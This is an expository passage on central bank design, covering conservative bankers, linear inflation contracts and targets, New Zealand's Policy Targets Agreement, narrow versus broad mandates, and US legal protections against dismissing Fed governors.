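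A conservative banker should not also choose the bank's goal. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, points out that Rogoff's argument applies to the banker as much as to society. In the example, society does best with a banker whose weight on output is 0.14. That banker would do best, by his or her own preferences, to hand policy to someone with a weight of about 0.05, who would want someone stricter still. A bank that could choose its own measure of success would eventually put no weight on employment, however much the public cared about it. Walsh suggests this may help explain why central bankers increasingly ask for mandates confined to inflation.

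### Overriding the banker after a large shock

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed keeping the conservative banker but letting the government override the banker's decisions, with some deterrent against doing so. The deterrent could be public embarrassment, or the time and effort of passing a law. It should be strong enough to protect the banker in normal times and weak enough for the threat of an override to matter in an emergency.

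Suppose the banker has a weight of 0.2 and people expect inflation of 0.8 percent. Once they have agreed wages, the government wants twice as much inflation as the banker chooses, whatever the shock. Imposing its own choice would reduce society's loss by 0.48 with no shock, 1.27 after a shock of −3 and 2.43 after a shock of −6. If the act of overriding the banker adds 2 to the government's loss, the banker can ignore the threat unless a shock is worse than about −5. For worse shocks, the banker raises inflation just enough that the government would not gain from an override. After a shock of −6, this means choosing inflation of 1.97 percent instead of 1.8. The government never has to use its power, but people who know about it will expect slightly more inflation than 0.8 percent.

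A government that can set the penalty for overriding the central banker can't do worse than it would under Rogoff's scheme, because it could always set the penalty high enough to rule out overrides. But the right penalty is hard to choose. If it is too low, the government will override the banker in ordinary years and the inflation bias will return.

### A penalty for each point of inflation

Rogoff's banker lowers average inflation but responds less well to shocks. Carl Walsh found in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) that a government could avoid this weaker response by changing the banker's rewards rather than the banker's preferences. The best such scheme is an inflation contract, which reduces the banker's reward as inflation rises.

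Suppose the banker shares society's preferences but also pays a penalty of t for each point of inflation. With b = 1, the banker tries to minimise

½[π² + λ(y − k)²] + tπ

The banker's best choice is where

π + λ(y − k) + t = 0

Replacing y with π − πᵉ + ε and solving for inflation gives

π = [λπᵉ + λ(k − ε) − t] / (1 + λ)

Expected inflation is then πᵉ = λk − t, the inflation bias minus the penalty. If the government sets t equal to λk, which is 2 in the example, people expect zero inflation. The banker then sets inflation at −ε/3, as under the best contingent rule, and society's expected loss is 5.5.

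A banker with discretion ignores the harm done when a known willingness to inflate raises the inflation people expect. The penalty makes the banker account for that harm, much as a pollution tax makes a factory account for the harm it does to its neighbours. Each point of inflation adds the same 2 to the penalty, in a boom or in a recession, so the penalty does not distort the response to shocks. A penalty on the square of inflation would distort it by making the banker behave like Rogoff's, who resists inflation more strongly the further it has already risen.

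The government also needs little information to apply the contract. Walsh showed that it works even when the central bank has private information about the economy, because the penalty depends only on observed inflation. This addresses Barro's worry that outsiders cannot tell a legitimate exception from a broken promise. Nobody has to decide whether inflation was justified. The penalty applies either way, so the banker allows inflation only when the benefit to output is large enough.

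Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, return to a version of the contract they first published in 1993. They suggest the penalty could be a smaller chance of a bonus or reappointment, or damage to the banker's reputation after outside experts review the bank's decisions. They think reputation probably matters much more than money to the experts who run central banks. A government has to find a penalty that a human banker cares about, whereas a programmer could write the penalty into an AI system's objective function.

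The contract's penalty of 2 is right only for a banker who shares society's preferences. If the government applies it to the conservative banker with a weight of 0.2, average inflation is 0.8 − 2, or −1.2 percent, and society's loss is 6.41, which is worse than appointing the same banker without a contract. If Blinder is right that central bankers aim only for normal output, the contract produces average inflation of −2 percent and a loss of 7.5, the same loss as discretion with the full inflation bias.

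| Arrangement | Average inflation (percent) | Fall in output after a shock of −3 (percent) | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's preferences, no contract | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Banker with a weight of 0.2 on output, no contract | 0.8 | 2.5 | 6.01 |
| Best conservative banker (weight of about 0.14), no contract | 0.55 | 2.6 | 5.96 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation, no contract | 0 | 3 | 6.25 |
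| Banker with society's preferences, penalty of 2 | 0 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Banker with a weight of 0.2 on output, penalty of 2 | −1.2 | 2.5 | 6.41 |
| Banker who aims only for normal output, penalty of 2 | −2 | 2 | 7.5 |

A government therefore has to know its banker quite well before setting the penalty. Walsh acknowledged that a central bank with different preferences from society's would need a more complicated contract than one based on inflation alone.

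### A target below the rate society wants

A government could get the same result without penalties by giving the bank a suitable inflation target. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that the target should equal the inflation rate society likes best, minus the inflation bias. In the example this is 0 − 2, or −2 percent. The banker then tries to minimise

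½[(π + 2)² + λ(y − k)²]

Since ½(π + 2)² equals ½π² + 2π + 2, this is Walsh's contract plus a constant, which does not affect the banker's choice. The banker again chooses −ε/3, and the loss is still 5.5. If society preferred 2 percent inflation, as most central banks now assume, the target would be zero.

Svensson's banker gives inflation and output the same relative weight as society does, but aims for a lower inflation rate. *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (Svensson, 1996) calls this banker "inflation-target conservative" and Rogoff's banker "weight conservative". In theory, a conservative target is better because it lowers average inflation without making output less stable.

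The bank would miss such a target almost every year, and the government would know this when setting it. Inflation in the example averages zero, two points above the target of -2 percent. If people believed the target, the banker would let prices fall by only 0.67 percent, and people would learn to ignore it. Svensson conceded that inflation might exceed such targets on average and that people might not fully believe them, but he still thought they would be much easier to introduce than contracts. However, a legislature would find it very hard to tell a good central banker from a bad one if the bank were supposed to miss its target.

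Targets are also more sensitive than contracts to mistakes about the banker's preferences. Beetsma and Jensen, in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, found that a linear contract does better than a target when the government is unsure of those preferences. Combining the two does better still but cannot fully correct the response to shocks.

### When the temptation changes from year to year

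So far the temptation to inflate has been constant, so a constant penalty or target could offset it. Suppose instead that society wants output 2 percent above normal in some years and 6 percent above normal in others, and that people know which kind of year it is when they agree wages. The right penalty is then 1 in the first kind of year and 3 in the second. A fixed penalty of 2 produces inflation of −1 percent in the first and 1 percent in the second.

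Persson and Tabellini show that a contract could still achieve the best result if the penalty changed along with the normal level of output. They doubt that anyone could write such a contract, because economists can estimate normal output only with a model, and different models give different estimates. Their best practical contract, which closely resembles central banks' actual inflation targets, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between inflation and a target. This penalty reduces the swings in inflation that people foresee, but it also discourages the banker from responding to real shocks, so the government has to compromise between the two.

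Conservative bankers become useful again for a similar reason. Herrendorf and Lockwood's *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored* assumes that people learn something about the coming shock before they agree wages. The wages they agree take into account the banker's expected response to this part of the shock, so that response changes inflation but not output. If the government cannot adjust the contract or target to match what people know, it should appoint a conservative banker as well as using the contract or target. In the worked example, if people can foresee half the variance of the shocks and a contract has already removed the average inflation bias, the best weight on output is about 0.19, still well below society's 0.5.

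Svensson reached a related conclusion for economies in which high unemployment tends to persist. The temptation to inflate this year depends on last year's unemployment, so a constant target removes only the average bias. To reach the best outcome, the government has to adjust the target as conditions change and choose a weight-conservative banker.

The temptation can change direction. When interest rates are near zero and spending is still too low, a central bank would like people to expect more inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. Persson and Tabellini find that the best contract might then reward inflation instead of punishing it. They roughly calculate that if interest rates are stuck at zero a quarter of the time and society prefers 2 percent inflation, the target for normal times rises to about 2.5 percent. If the ordinary inflation bias is about 0.6 percentage points,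 the two problems cancel out and the contract should treat misses above and below the target alike. They would also excuse the bank from its target while rates are at zero, which no central bank's framework yet does.

### Giving the bank a goal that society does not have

Rogoff and Svensson changed the weights and targets on things that society already cares about. In *Optimal Monetary Policy Inertia*, Woodford (1999) considered giving the central bank a goal that society does not have, namely to avoid changing interest rates.

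Central banks usually move interest rates in small steps. Woodford cites an estimate by Brian Sack that, under Alan Greenspan, the Fed each quarter closed only about 37 percent of the gap between its current rate and the rate it was heading for. Many economists saw this as timidity, because a bank that already knew rates had to rise could have raised them at once.

Woodford's explanation is that households and firms respond mostly to long-term interest rates. A two-year rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates that people expect over the next eight quarters. Raising the short-term rate by 2 points for one quarter therefore raises the two-year rate by about a quarter of a point. Raising it by half a point for a year has the same effect with a much smaller change in the short-term rate. Smaller changes are better for society because very high rates make people waste effort to avoid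 holding cash, and the central bank cannot cut rates far below zero.

A bank with discretion cannot credibly promise to keep rates high after a shock has passed, because by then it will have no reason to do so. People foresee this, so long-term rates barely move when the shock hits. A bank that dislikes changing its interest rate will keep it high for longer, and people expect it to. Woodford therefore proposed adding the squared change in the interest rate to the bank's loss function, although these changes do not matter to society in themselves.

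His argument also identifies a problem that the simpler models leave out. In the worked example, discretion produces the right response to shocks but the wrong average inflation rate, so a contract only has to correct the average. When today's spending depends on what people expect the bank to do later, discretion also produces the wrong response to shocks, so removing the inflation bias solves only part of the problem.

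### Who enforces the contract?

Every scheme so far assumes that the government will keep its side of the bargain. McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the temptation to inflate but "merely relocate it". Suppose people trust Walsh's contract and agree wages on the assumption of zero inflation. The government would then want inflation to be 1.33 points higher than the banker intends, because that would reduce society's loss by 1.33. To enforce the contract, it would have to punish the banker for doing what it now wants. A banker who expects the government to waive the penalty will inflate, people will foresee this, and inflation will return to 2 percent.

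Rogoff had already considered a stronger version of this objection in 1986, that the central bank is a "mere veil" because the government would immediately overrule any decision it really disliked. He thought the objection serious, but pointed out that legislatures are slow. Surprise inflation works only until people can renegotiate their wages, so a law that takes a year to change may offer enough protection. He argued that legislators would not all agree to hurry, because surprise inflation helps debtors at the expense of creditors, and some legislators would want to use every available means of delay.

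Walsh likewise argued that changing an institution is harder for a government than changing a policy, particularly if the government needs a supermajority or has to announce the change. He also thought a government could credibly threaten to dismiss a central banker. It may privately welcome a burst of inflation, but it will still want people to expect low inflation next year, and replacing the banker can lower their expectations.

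Others include such costs in formal models. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, assume that replacing a central banker is costly and find that delegation then lets more economies sustain zero inflation. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply to McCallum that political institutions make the contract costly to renegotiate.

McCallum's main point still holds after these replies, since a contract helps only if something outside it makes the government lose by breaking it. The worked example gives an idea of how large that loss must be. Under Walsh's contract, the government gains 1.33 by waiving the penalty, whatever the shock, because the banker already responds to shocks as the government would. Any loss above 1.33 is therefore enough to deter a waiver. With a conservative banker, the gain from interfering grows as a recession deepens,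 so the protection is most likely to fail when the banker is most unpopular.

### Strong rewards for one measured goal

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why employers often avoid strong performance pay even when they can measure part of a job well. Teachers who are paid according to test scores will spend more time on the tests and less on curiosity or good writing, which are harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Avinash Dixit applied this reasoning to public agencies, which tend to have several tasks and several masters who disagree about them.

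The central banker in Walsh's basic model makes only one decision and so has no other task to neglect. Real central banks also lend to banks in trouble, and many supervise banks. In discussing actual reforms, Walsh drew on Holmström and Milgrom. He thought strong rewards suited the long run, when monetary policy affects little except prices. For the short run, when a central bank has to weigh inflation against employment, he recommended weaker rewards and perhaps some limits on the bank's freedom.

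Persson and Tabellini give an example from the years of near-zero interest rates, when central banks bought large quantities of bonds to stimulate spending. These purchases may make a later financial crisis more likely. If the bank takes only part of this risk into account, it will buy too many bonds under a contract that sets the same inflation target in all conditions. Their preferred remedy is to add financial stability to the bank's responsibilities. But this gives the bank another goal, and success at it is much harder to measure than inflation.

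Inflation is an imperfect measure of a central banker's work. Policy affects it only after a long delay, so a banker can blame any missed target on shocks that arrived in the meantime, and sometimes the banker is right. Under a linear penalty, good and bad luck cancel out on average, but not for a banker who may lose the job after a single bad year.

### New Zealand's agreement as a contract

New Zealand passed its Reserve Bank Act in 1989, before Walsh or Persson and Tabellini had published their contract proposals. The idea of an agreement came partly from wider public-sector reform. Te Ara's *Legislating for independence*, an entry in the country's official encyclopedia, says the Treasury tended to see the central bank as another state-owned enterprise, like the railways. *Transparent Monetary Policy*, a history of the country's inflation targets, describes the result as hiring an inflation-averse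 central banker and giving them independence and a mandate to lower inflation. New Zealand thus combined Rogoff's approach with something like a contract.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 made stable prices the only goal of monetary policy. Before appointing or reappointing a governor, the finance minister had to sign a public Policy Targets Agreement with them. Finance minister David Caygill and governor Don Brash signed the first in March 1990. It defined stable prices as consumer price inflation of 0 to 2 percent and listed events that could justify a miss, including changes in sales taxes and outbreaks of livestock disease. The government could dismiss Brash if he missed the target. The minister could override the agreement, but only publicly.

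Walsh thought New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 was the closest to a performance contract of all the reforms he examined. But its penalty was dismissal, so the governor might face no penalty for a small miss and lose his job over a larger one. In Walsh's ideal contract, the penalty grows by the same amount with each point of inflation. *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (Walsh, 1995) found that a dismissal rule can work well if the inflation rate that triggers it allows for supply shocks and errors in measuring prices, as the Act roughly did. However, the minister and governor could renegotiate the target, and a government tempted to inflate will want to set the limit too high. Walsh concluded that the Act would reduce the inflation bias without eliminating it.

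Later events fit this prediction fairly well. Brash (2008) recalls in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* that after the 1990 election, the deadline for getting inflation below 2 percent moved from the end of 1992 to the end of 1993. The bank met the target by the end of 1991 anyway. The upper limit later rose to 3 percent, and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Remit amended* (2023) kept a 1 to 3 percent range but removed an employment objective that an earlier government had added. Temptation may not explain the wider range, since a central bank with imperfect control over inflation will often miss a band only two points wide.

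The threat of dismissal was first seriously tested in 1995, when the bank forecast consumer price inflation above 3 percent. The bank argued that underlying inflation, by its own estimate, would peak at 1.9 percent, just inside the target range. Walsh took this as a sign that a bank could escape accountability by redefining the measure. Inflation was still slightly above 2 percent in 1996, yet Brash remained governor until 2002. Outsiders cannot tell whether the exceptions in the agreement worked as intended or the government was reluctant to carry out its threat.

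Surveys that Walsh reports show that expected inflation fell only after actual inflation had fallen, which suggests that people did not believe the contract at once. In one test, Svensson found that people did not trust the target until mid-1992, when inflation had already been within the range for more than six months. More favourably, Michael Hutchison found that the public's forecasts moved closer to the bank's own after the Act, and that both had been too pessimistic about how fast inflation would fall.

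Brash, judging his own record, thought the agreement restrained the government as well as the bank. He could not recall any minister or governing-party member of parliament criticising the bank for keeping policy too tight during his fourteen years as governor. A minister who had signed the target could hardly complain about high interest rates unless inflation was below the range or about to fall below it.

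## Narrow and broad mandates

Walsh's basic contract penalises only inflation, and New Zealand's 1989 Act came close to it by giving the central bank a single goal. Most central banks have several goals, and the laws that set them differ in how they rank the goals and in who sets numerical targets for them.

### Who chooses the number

The founding treaty of the European Union (1957), as amended at Maastricht, requires the European Central Bank (ECB) to put stable prices first and to support the union's general economic policies "without prejudice to this objective". Those policies have many aims, including balanced growth, full employment, social progress and a better environment.

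The treaty gives no figure for inflation, so the ECB's Governing Council (the bank's executive board and the heads of the euro countries' national central banks) chose one. In 1998 it defined stable prices as inflation below 2 percent, and in 2003 it added that it would aim for a rate "below, but close to, two per cent". According to the ECB's overview of its strategy, the council replaced this in 2021 with a 2 percent target and began to treat misses above and below it as equally bad.

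The Federal Reserve has a dual mandate of stable prices and maximum employment. Its policy committee announced a 2 percent inflation target in 2012 but declined to set a target for employment, because the highest sustainable level changes over time for reasons that monetary policy does not control. In 2020 the committee decided to let inflation run moderately above 2 percent after periods below it, and in 2025 it dropped this approach, both times without a vote in Congress.

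The British Chancellor writes to the Bank of England at least once a year to specify the inflation target. In December 2003 Gordon Brown lowered it from 2.5 to 2 percent and switched to a different price index. The Bank of England therefore has instrument independence but very little goal independence. The ECB has more goal independence than its strict ranking of objectives suggests, because it decides what counts as stable prices.

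| Central bank | Goals in law | Inflation target | Who chooses the figure | Who can change the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Stable prices first, then support for EU policies | 2 percent | The bank's Governing Council | All member states, by treaty |
| Federal Reserve | Employment and stable prices, unranked | 2 percent | The Fed's rate-setting committee | Congress |
| Bank of England | Stable prices first, then support for the government's aims | 2 percent | The Chancellor | Parliament |
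| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Stable prices (also employment until 2023) | 1 to 3 percent, with a focus on 2 | The finance minister | Parliament, or the government for up to a year |

### New Zealand adds a goal and removes it

In 2018 a Labour-led government added employment to its agreement with New Zealand's central bank, and a change in the law took effect the next year. Indian Newslink's *Reserve Bank remit change triggers realignment of goals* quotes the resulting clause, which required the bank's rate-setting committee to look at "a broad range of labour market indicators" and form a view of how employment compared with its maximum sustainable level. The clause gave no figure, so the committee had to estimate both the level of employment and the level it should aim for.

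Inflation rose above the target range in mid-2021 and was still above it in 2023, when the National and ACT parties campaigned to remove the employment goal. They won, and the repeal was the new government's first piece of legislation (RNZ, 2023). Parliament passed it in two days under a procedure for urgent bills. Finance minister Nicola Willis argued that stable prices were the best way to increase employment over time, according to Zawya's *New Zealand passes law returning central bank to single inflation mandate*.

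Willis's officials had recommended a milder change. The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) agreed that price stability should come first, but preferred to put this in the remit, which the minister can reissue without changing the law. The Treasury thought a stable law helped maintain confidence in the bank's independence. It also noted that, according to the bank, the employment goal had made no material difference to the bank's decisions.

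The bank had based this on a review of its policy from 2017 to 2022. Employment had been above its sustainable level when inflationary pressure was strong, but not when the outlook for inflation was weak, so a rate change that served one goal also served the other. The bank was judging its own decisions by its own estimate of sustainable employment, but the finding is plausible because changes in spending push inflation and employment in the same direction. The goals conflict mainly after a supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, which raises inflation while reducing output.

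The Treasury's remaining argument for repeal was that if people believe a central bank will tolerate inflation to protect jobs, they may expect more inflation and so help cause it. The Treasury presented this as a risk but did not estimate its size. International experience offers little support for the argument. Inflation peaked at 7.3 percent in New Zealand in 2022, at about 9 percent in the United States, and at more than 10 percent in Britain and the euro area, where the law puts prices first. Energy costs rose more in Europe, so these figures do not show that ranking the goals is useless, but they make it hard to blame New Zealand's inflation on its employment goal.

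Australia moved in the opposite direction a year later. According to The New Daily (2024), a new law gave its central bank two objectives, price stability and full employment. The prosperity and welfare of the Australian people, which had been a third objective since 1959, became an "overarching purpose".

The dispute in New Zealand has since reopened. New Zealand First, one of the governing parties, backed restoring the employment goal in July 2026, as interest.co.nz's *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'* (2026) reported, and Labour promised in August to restore it. Economists quoted in BusinessDesk's *Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial* said the change would not make much difference. After the November election, a preliminary count gave National, ACT and New Zealand First 67 of the 131 seats, one more than they needed for a majority.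 EconoTimes' *New Zealand Vote May Lower RBNZ Mandate Risk, FXStreet Says* (2026) reported that analysts saw less risk of a new mandate. That view may be premature, since the majority depends on New Zealand First, which wants a new mandate, and formal coalition talks had yet to begin in late November.

### The case for a single goal

Ruth Richardson, New Zealand's finance minister from 1990 to 1993, wrote a column opposing the restoration of the employment goal. She argued that a single mandate gives "a clear yardstick", because anyone can see whether inflation stayed near its target. Farrar (2026) quotes the column with approval in *Ruth calls it straight*.

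A central bank with two goals and one interest rate is harder to judge than a bank with one goal. Suppose inflation is 4 percent and unemployment is 2 percentage points above normal. Raising the interest rate helps with inflation but makes unemployment worse, and cutting it does the opposite. The bank can defend either decision by pointing to one of its goals. It is also deciding who will be worse off, since a rate rise hurts borrowers and people who lose their jobs, while inflation hurts people with savings or fixed incomes. Supporters of a narrow mandate do not want unelected officials to make that choice.

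A single inflation goal leaves a central banker more choice than it seems to, because it does not specify how much weight to put on output. Suppose suitable contracts have removed the inflation bias for two central bankers from the worked example, with weights on output of 0.5 and 0.2. The second still accepts deeper recessions to keep inflation steadier. But inflation averages zero under both, so a legislature that checked only average inflation would judge them equally successful.

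Richardson also claimed that there is no trade-off between stable prices and employment. This is true in the long run, but New Zealand's goal was a sustainable level of employment, not a permanent gain. The bank does face a trade-off for a year or two after a supply shock, and that is when a second goal could affect its decisions.

### What a single goal leaves out

The years before 2008 are the best evidence for a broader mandate. British inflation stayed close to its target for about a decade, and the Bank of England had an almost perfect record by Richardson's standard. Meanwhile, British banks were taking risks that led to a run on Northern Rock in 2007 and a government rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008.

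Monnet argues in *The Democratic Challenge of Central Bank Credit Policies* that this kind of failure is hard to prevent by drafting a better mandate. He describes central banks as insurers because they supply money to banks and governments when nobody else will. The contract between a state and its insurer is bound to be incomplete, since nobody can list every emergency in advance or foresee how the bank's actions will interact with other policies. He thinks central bank mandates have never been precise. The years from 1990 to 2007 seemed simple partly because economists and central bankers paid little attention to these interactions.

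Monnet does not want central banks to choose extra goals for themselves. He thinks they lack the legitimacy to make political choices, such as which kinds of lending deserve support. He also worries that governments would use an ambitious central bank as an excuse to do less. He proposes a European Credit Council that would debate such choices and strengthen the European Parliament's influence over them. If the law does not rank the goals in a broad mandate, either the central bank or a continuing political process has to settle conflicts between them.

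### Mandates under stress since 2008

The Bank of England cut its policy rate to 0.5 percent in March 2009 and judged that it could not usefully go much lower, so it began creating new reserves to buy government bonds, a policy called quantitative easing. These purchases raise bond prices and so reduce long-term interest rates. A bond that pays £3 a year for ever yields 3 percent if it costs £100, but only 2.5 percent if it costs £120.

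Inflation targets did not prevent central banks from buying bonds. When inflation was likely to fall too low, a bank with only an inflation target had good reason to find another way of stimulating spending. A narrow goal limits what a central bank may aim at, but it may place almost no limit on the means. The Bank of England eventually bought £895 billion of bonds, and Lastra puts the programme at around 40 percent of British national income at its height. The Treasury agreed to cover any losses, so taxpayers bore the risk of the Bank's decision.

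The purchases also made government borrowing cheaper. On its website, the Bank described two ways the policy worked, by lowering interest rates and by raising asset prices, which makes the owners of those assets richer and raises distributive questions. Lastra cites Adair Turner, a former financial regulator, who told a House of Lords committee in 2021 that the policy also worked in a third way, by "lubricating a fiscal expansion". A bond purchase looks the same whether its purpose is to raise inflation to the target, calm a panic or help the government to borrow, so outsiders had to rely on the Bank's account of its motives.

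The Bank of England's goals of controlling inflation and protecting financial stability came into conflict in September 2022. Its rate-setting committee was raising interest rates to fight inflation and had just voted to start selling bonds. Days later, bond prices fell so fast that pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds over the next two and a half weeks to stop this, and had sold them by January. It could justify the purchases because Parliament had given it a separate objective for financial stability after the 2008 crisis, and a committee to pursue it. An inflation target alone would have been a poor guide, since buying bonds normally stimulates spending, which tends to raise inflation.

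The ECB has kept its original ranking of objectives but widened its activities by interpreting its mandate broadly. In its latest strategy statement, the ECB (2025) calls financial stability "a precondition for price stability" and argues that climate change has profound implications for prices. It lists asset purchases and negative interest rates among its possible instruments, and intends to consider new ones as needed. These positions are reasonable, but nearly everything in an economy affects prices eventually, so the same reasoning could justify almost any policy.

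Germany's constitutional court ruled in May 2020 that the ECB had not shown that its government bond purchases were proportionate, because it had not weighed their benefits for inflation against their effects on savers, house prices and public debt. The EU's Court of Justice had already upheld the programme. The ECB supplied further documents, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued. In its strategy statement, the ECB now promises to assess proportionality when it chooses its instruments.

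When inflation returned, the ECB still put price stability first. It raised its main policy rate from −0.5 percent in July 2022 to 4 percent in September 2023, although this made borrowing more expensive for heavily indebted governments. On the day of the first increase, it also announced a scheme to buy the bonds of member states whose borrowing costs rose without good economic reason. The narrow mandate thus determined the direction of interest rates, but it did not prevent the bank from becoming involved in government finance.

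Whether a mandate is labelled narrow or broad can be a poor guide to how a central bank handles climate policy. The ECB, which has the strictest ranking of objectives of the three, began in 2022 to favour companies with better climate records when it bought corporate bonds. It could cite the environmental aims in the treaty as well as price stability. In Britain an elected minister, the Chancellor, made the decision by adding the transition to a net-zero economy to the Bank of England's remit in 2021. The Fed's dual mandate does not mention the environment, and Jerome Powell, then its chair, said in 2023 that the Fed would not be a climate policymaker.

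Lastra concludes that the narrow model of 1990 to 2007 is giving way to one with several objectives and "porous boundaries", though the new model is not yet settled. She warns that a wider role brings central banks closer to politics, and thinks their governance needs reform.

### Powers "attenuated from monetary policy"

In the United States, a wider role has become a legal risk to independence. In June 2026, the Supreme Court left Fed governors' protection from dismissal in place, relying on a tradition of keeping politics out of monetary policy. The Fed also supervises banks and limits the fees on debit card payments. In footnote 6 of *Trump v. Cook*, the majority upheld the Fed "with its existing enforcement authorities", but declined to suggest that Congress could give it additional regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". It did not explain how distant a power would have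 to be to count as attenuated.

Justice Barrett, who dissented, asked whether all of the Fed's existing regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy and, if some are not, whether they are "grandfathered in". She also asked whether history might justify exceptions for other agencies, and complained that the majority had not answered.

Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* reads the footnote as protecting all of the Fed's current functions and leaving new ones in doubt. If Congress told the Fed to regulate hedge funds, for example, the Fed could argue that those rules affect the supply of credit, much as interest rates do. But two other federal agencies also regulate banks, and the Court has not exempted them from presidential control.

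*Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?* (Tarullo 2025) discusses an executive order that seeks to put the Fed's regulatory work, but not its monetary policy, under presidential oversight. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, took a similar position at his confirmation hearing. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, he said the Fed's independence is "at its peak in the operational conduct of monetary policy" and did not extend it to bank supervision.

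The same governors set interest rates and regulate banks, which makes it difficult to protect them in only one of these roles. Brookings points out that a president who could dismiss a governor over bank regulation could use it as a pretext when they really disagreed about interest rates. A president would have more such pretexts if governors were given more responsibilities.

### What outsiders can check

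A legislature can hold a central bank to a goal only if it can tell whether the bank has met it. It helps if someone other than the bank does the measuring. The EU's statistical office compiles the price index that the ECB uses, so the bank cannot improve its record by adjusting the figures. The index largely omits the cost of owning a home. The ECB would like to include this cost and meanwhile estimates it as a cross-check. Maximum employment is harder to measure, and the New Zealand Treasury warned that aiming at poorly measured goals can cause policy errors. Financial stability is harder still to measure, because a year without a crisis may be due to luck rather than good supervision.

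The mandate also needs a date or period for judging the result. The New Zealand Parliament's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023* requires stable prices "over the medium term", and the ECB uses the same phrase for its target, but neither defines it. The Fed's 2020 promise of inflation that averaged 2 percent also did not give the number of years over which to take the average. Some flexibility is sensible because interest rates may take years to have their full effect on prices. But New Zealand's inflation was above the target range for about three years from mid-2021, and the mandate does not establish whether that was a failure or still within the medium term. The country's first agreement, in 1990, had a deadline that anyone could check.

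If a central bank has more than one goal, someone has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. The ECB's treaty ranks the bank's goals, unlike the Fed's statute. Even a clear ranking does not specify how much unemployment the bank should accept to bring inflation down a year sooner. In the worked example, λ, the weight on output, determines that trade-off. A program that minimised society's loss would need a value for λ before it could choose an interest rate, and none of the four mandates contains one.

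The law also has to specify who may change the mandate. New Zealand's government can replace or suspend the bank's objective for up to a year by formal order, without going to Parliament. The Treasury advised against using this power in 2023 because doing so would remind investors how easily a government could override the bank. The ECB's goal, by contrast, is set by treaty, so a badly chosen one would remain in force until every member state agreed to change it.

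The ECB and the Fed also set the inflation targets that others judge them by. The ECB had good arguments for changing its target in 2021, since inflation had been too low for most of a decade and the old wording seemed to treat 2 percent as a ceiling. It expects to assess its strategy again in 2030, and no elected body will have to approve the result.

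## Appointment, fixed terms and protection from dismissal

A government can get the interest rate it wants without changing the central bank's mandate if it controls the people who set the rate. Central bank laws therefore usually limit how politicians can appoint, fund and dismiss those people.

### How the safeguards work

In the United States, the Senate must confirm the president's nominees to the Fed's seven-member board, which makes it harder to install a loyalist unless the president's party controls the Senate. The governors' 14-year terms are staggered so that one ends every two years. A president who filled only these regular vacancies would choose two governors in four years, and would need a second term to choose a majority. But governors often leave early, which gives presidents more appointments. For example, Lisa Cook, whom President Trump has been trying to dismiss since August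 2025, joined the board in 2022 to complete the last two years of Janet Yellen's term.

Long terms work best when officials cannot be reappointed, because someone hoping for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A Fed governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed, and members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term. The Fed's chair is more exposed to this pressure, since the president decides every four years whether to renominate them. The Bank of England's outside committee members serve three-year terms that the Chancellor can renew.

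A fixed term gives little protection if the government can end it at will. For-cause removal rules allow dismissal only for misconduct or a similar reason, not for policy disagreement. They also guard against threats of dismissal, since a governor who fears losing the job may change a vote. In the United States, the president decides whether there is cause, and courts can review the decision. In the euro area, only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the ECB's executive board, and only at the bank's request.

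A government gains less from any one appointment when a committee votes on policy. The seven members of the Federal Reserve's board of governors vote on American interest rates with five presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. Each regional bank's directors choose its president with the board's approval. Four governors loyal to the government would have only four of the twelve votes, but they would be a majority of the board. Because the board can remove the regional banks' officers, they could eventually change the presidents' votes too.

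Congress can pressure most agencies by threatening to cut their funding, but the Fed sets its own budget and pays for it out of its income, mainly interest on the bonds it owns.

Central banks are also restricted in lending to the government, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank controls how much money the bank creates, whoever sets the interest rate. The Fed may therefore buy government bonds only on the open market, and the EU treaty has a similar rule. The government must first find private investors willing to lend, and the central bank then decides whether to buy the bonds from them. A central bank can still finance a great deal of government borrowing this way, as the purchases after 2008 showed.

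### The rule for other agencies

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional.

The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about another dismissed FTC commissioner. The Court had upheld the protection in that case because it considered the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". The commission wrote reports for Congress and advised courts, so in the Court's view it used none of the president's power. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC now enforces more than 80 statutes, makes binding rules and collects billions of dollars in penalties. An agency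 that carries out a law against private parties uses executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Constitution gives all of that power to the president. Roberts concluded that presidents must be able to dismiss the officials who use it, because otherwise voters could not hold the president responsible for what those officials do.

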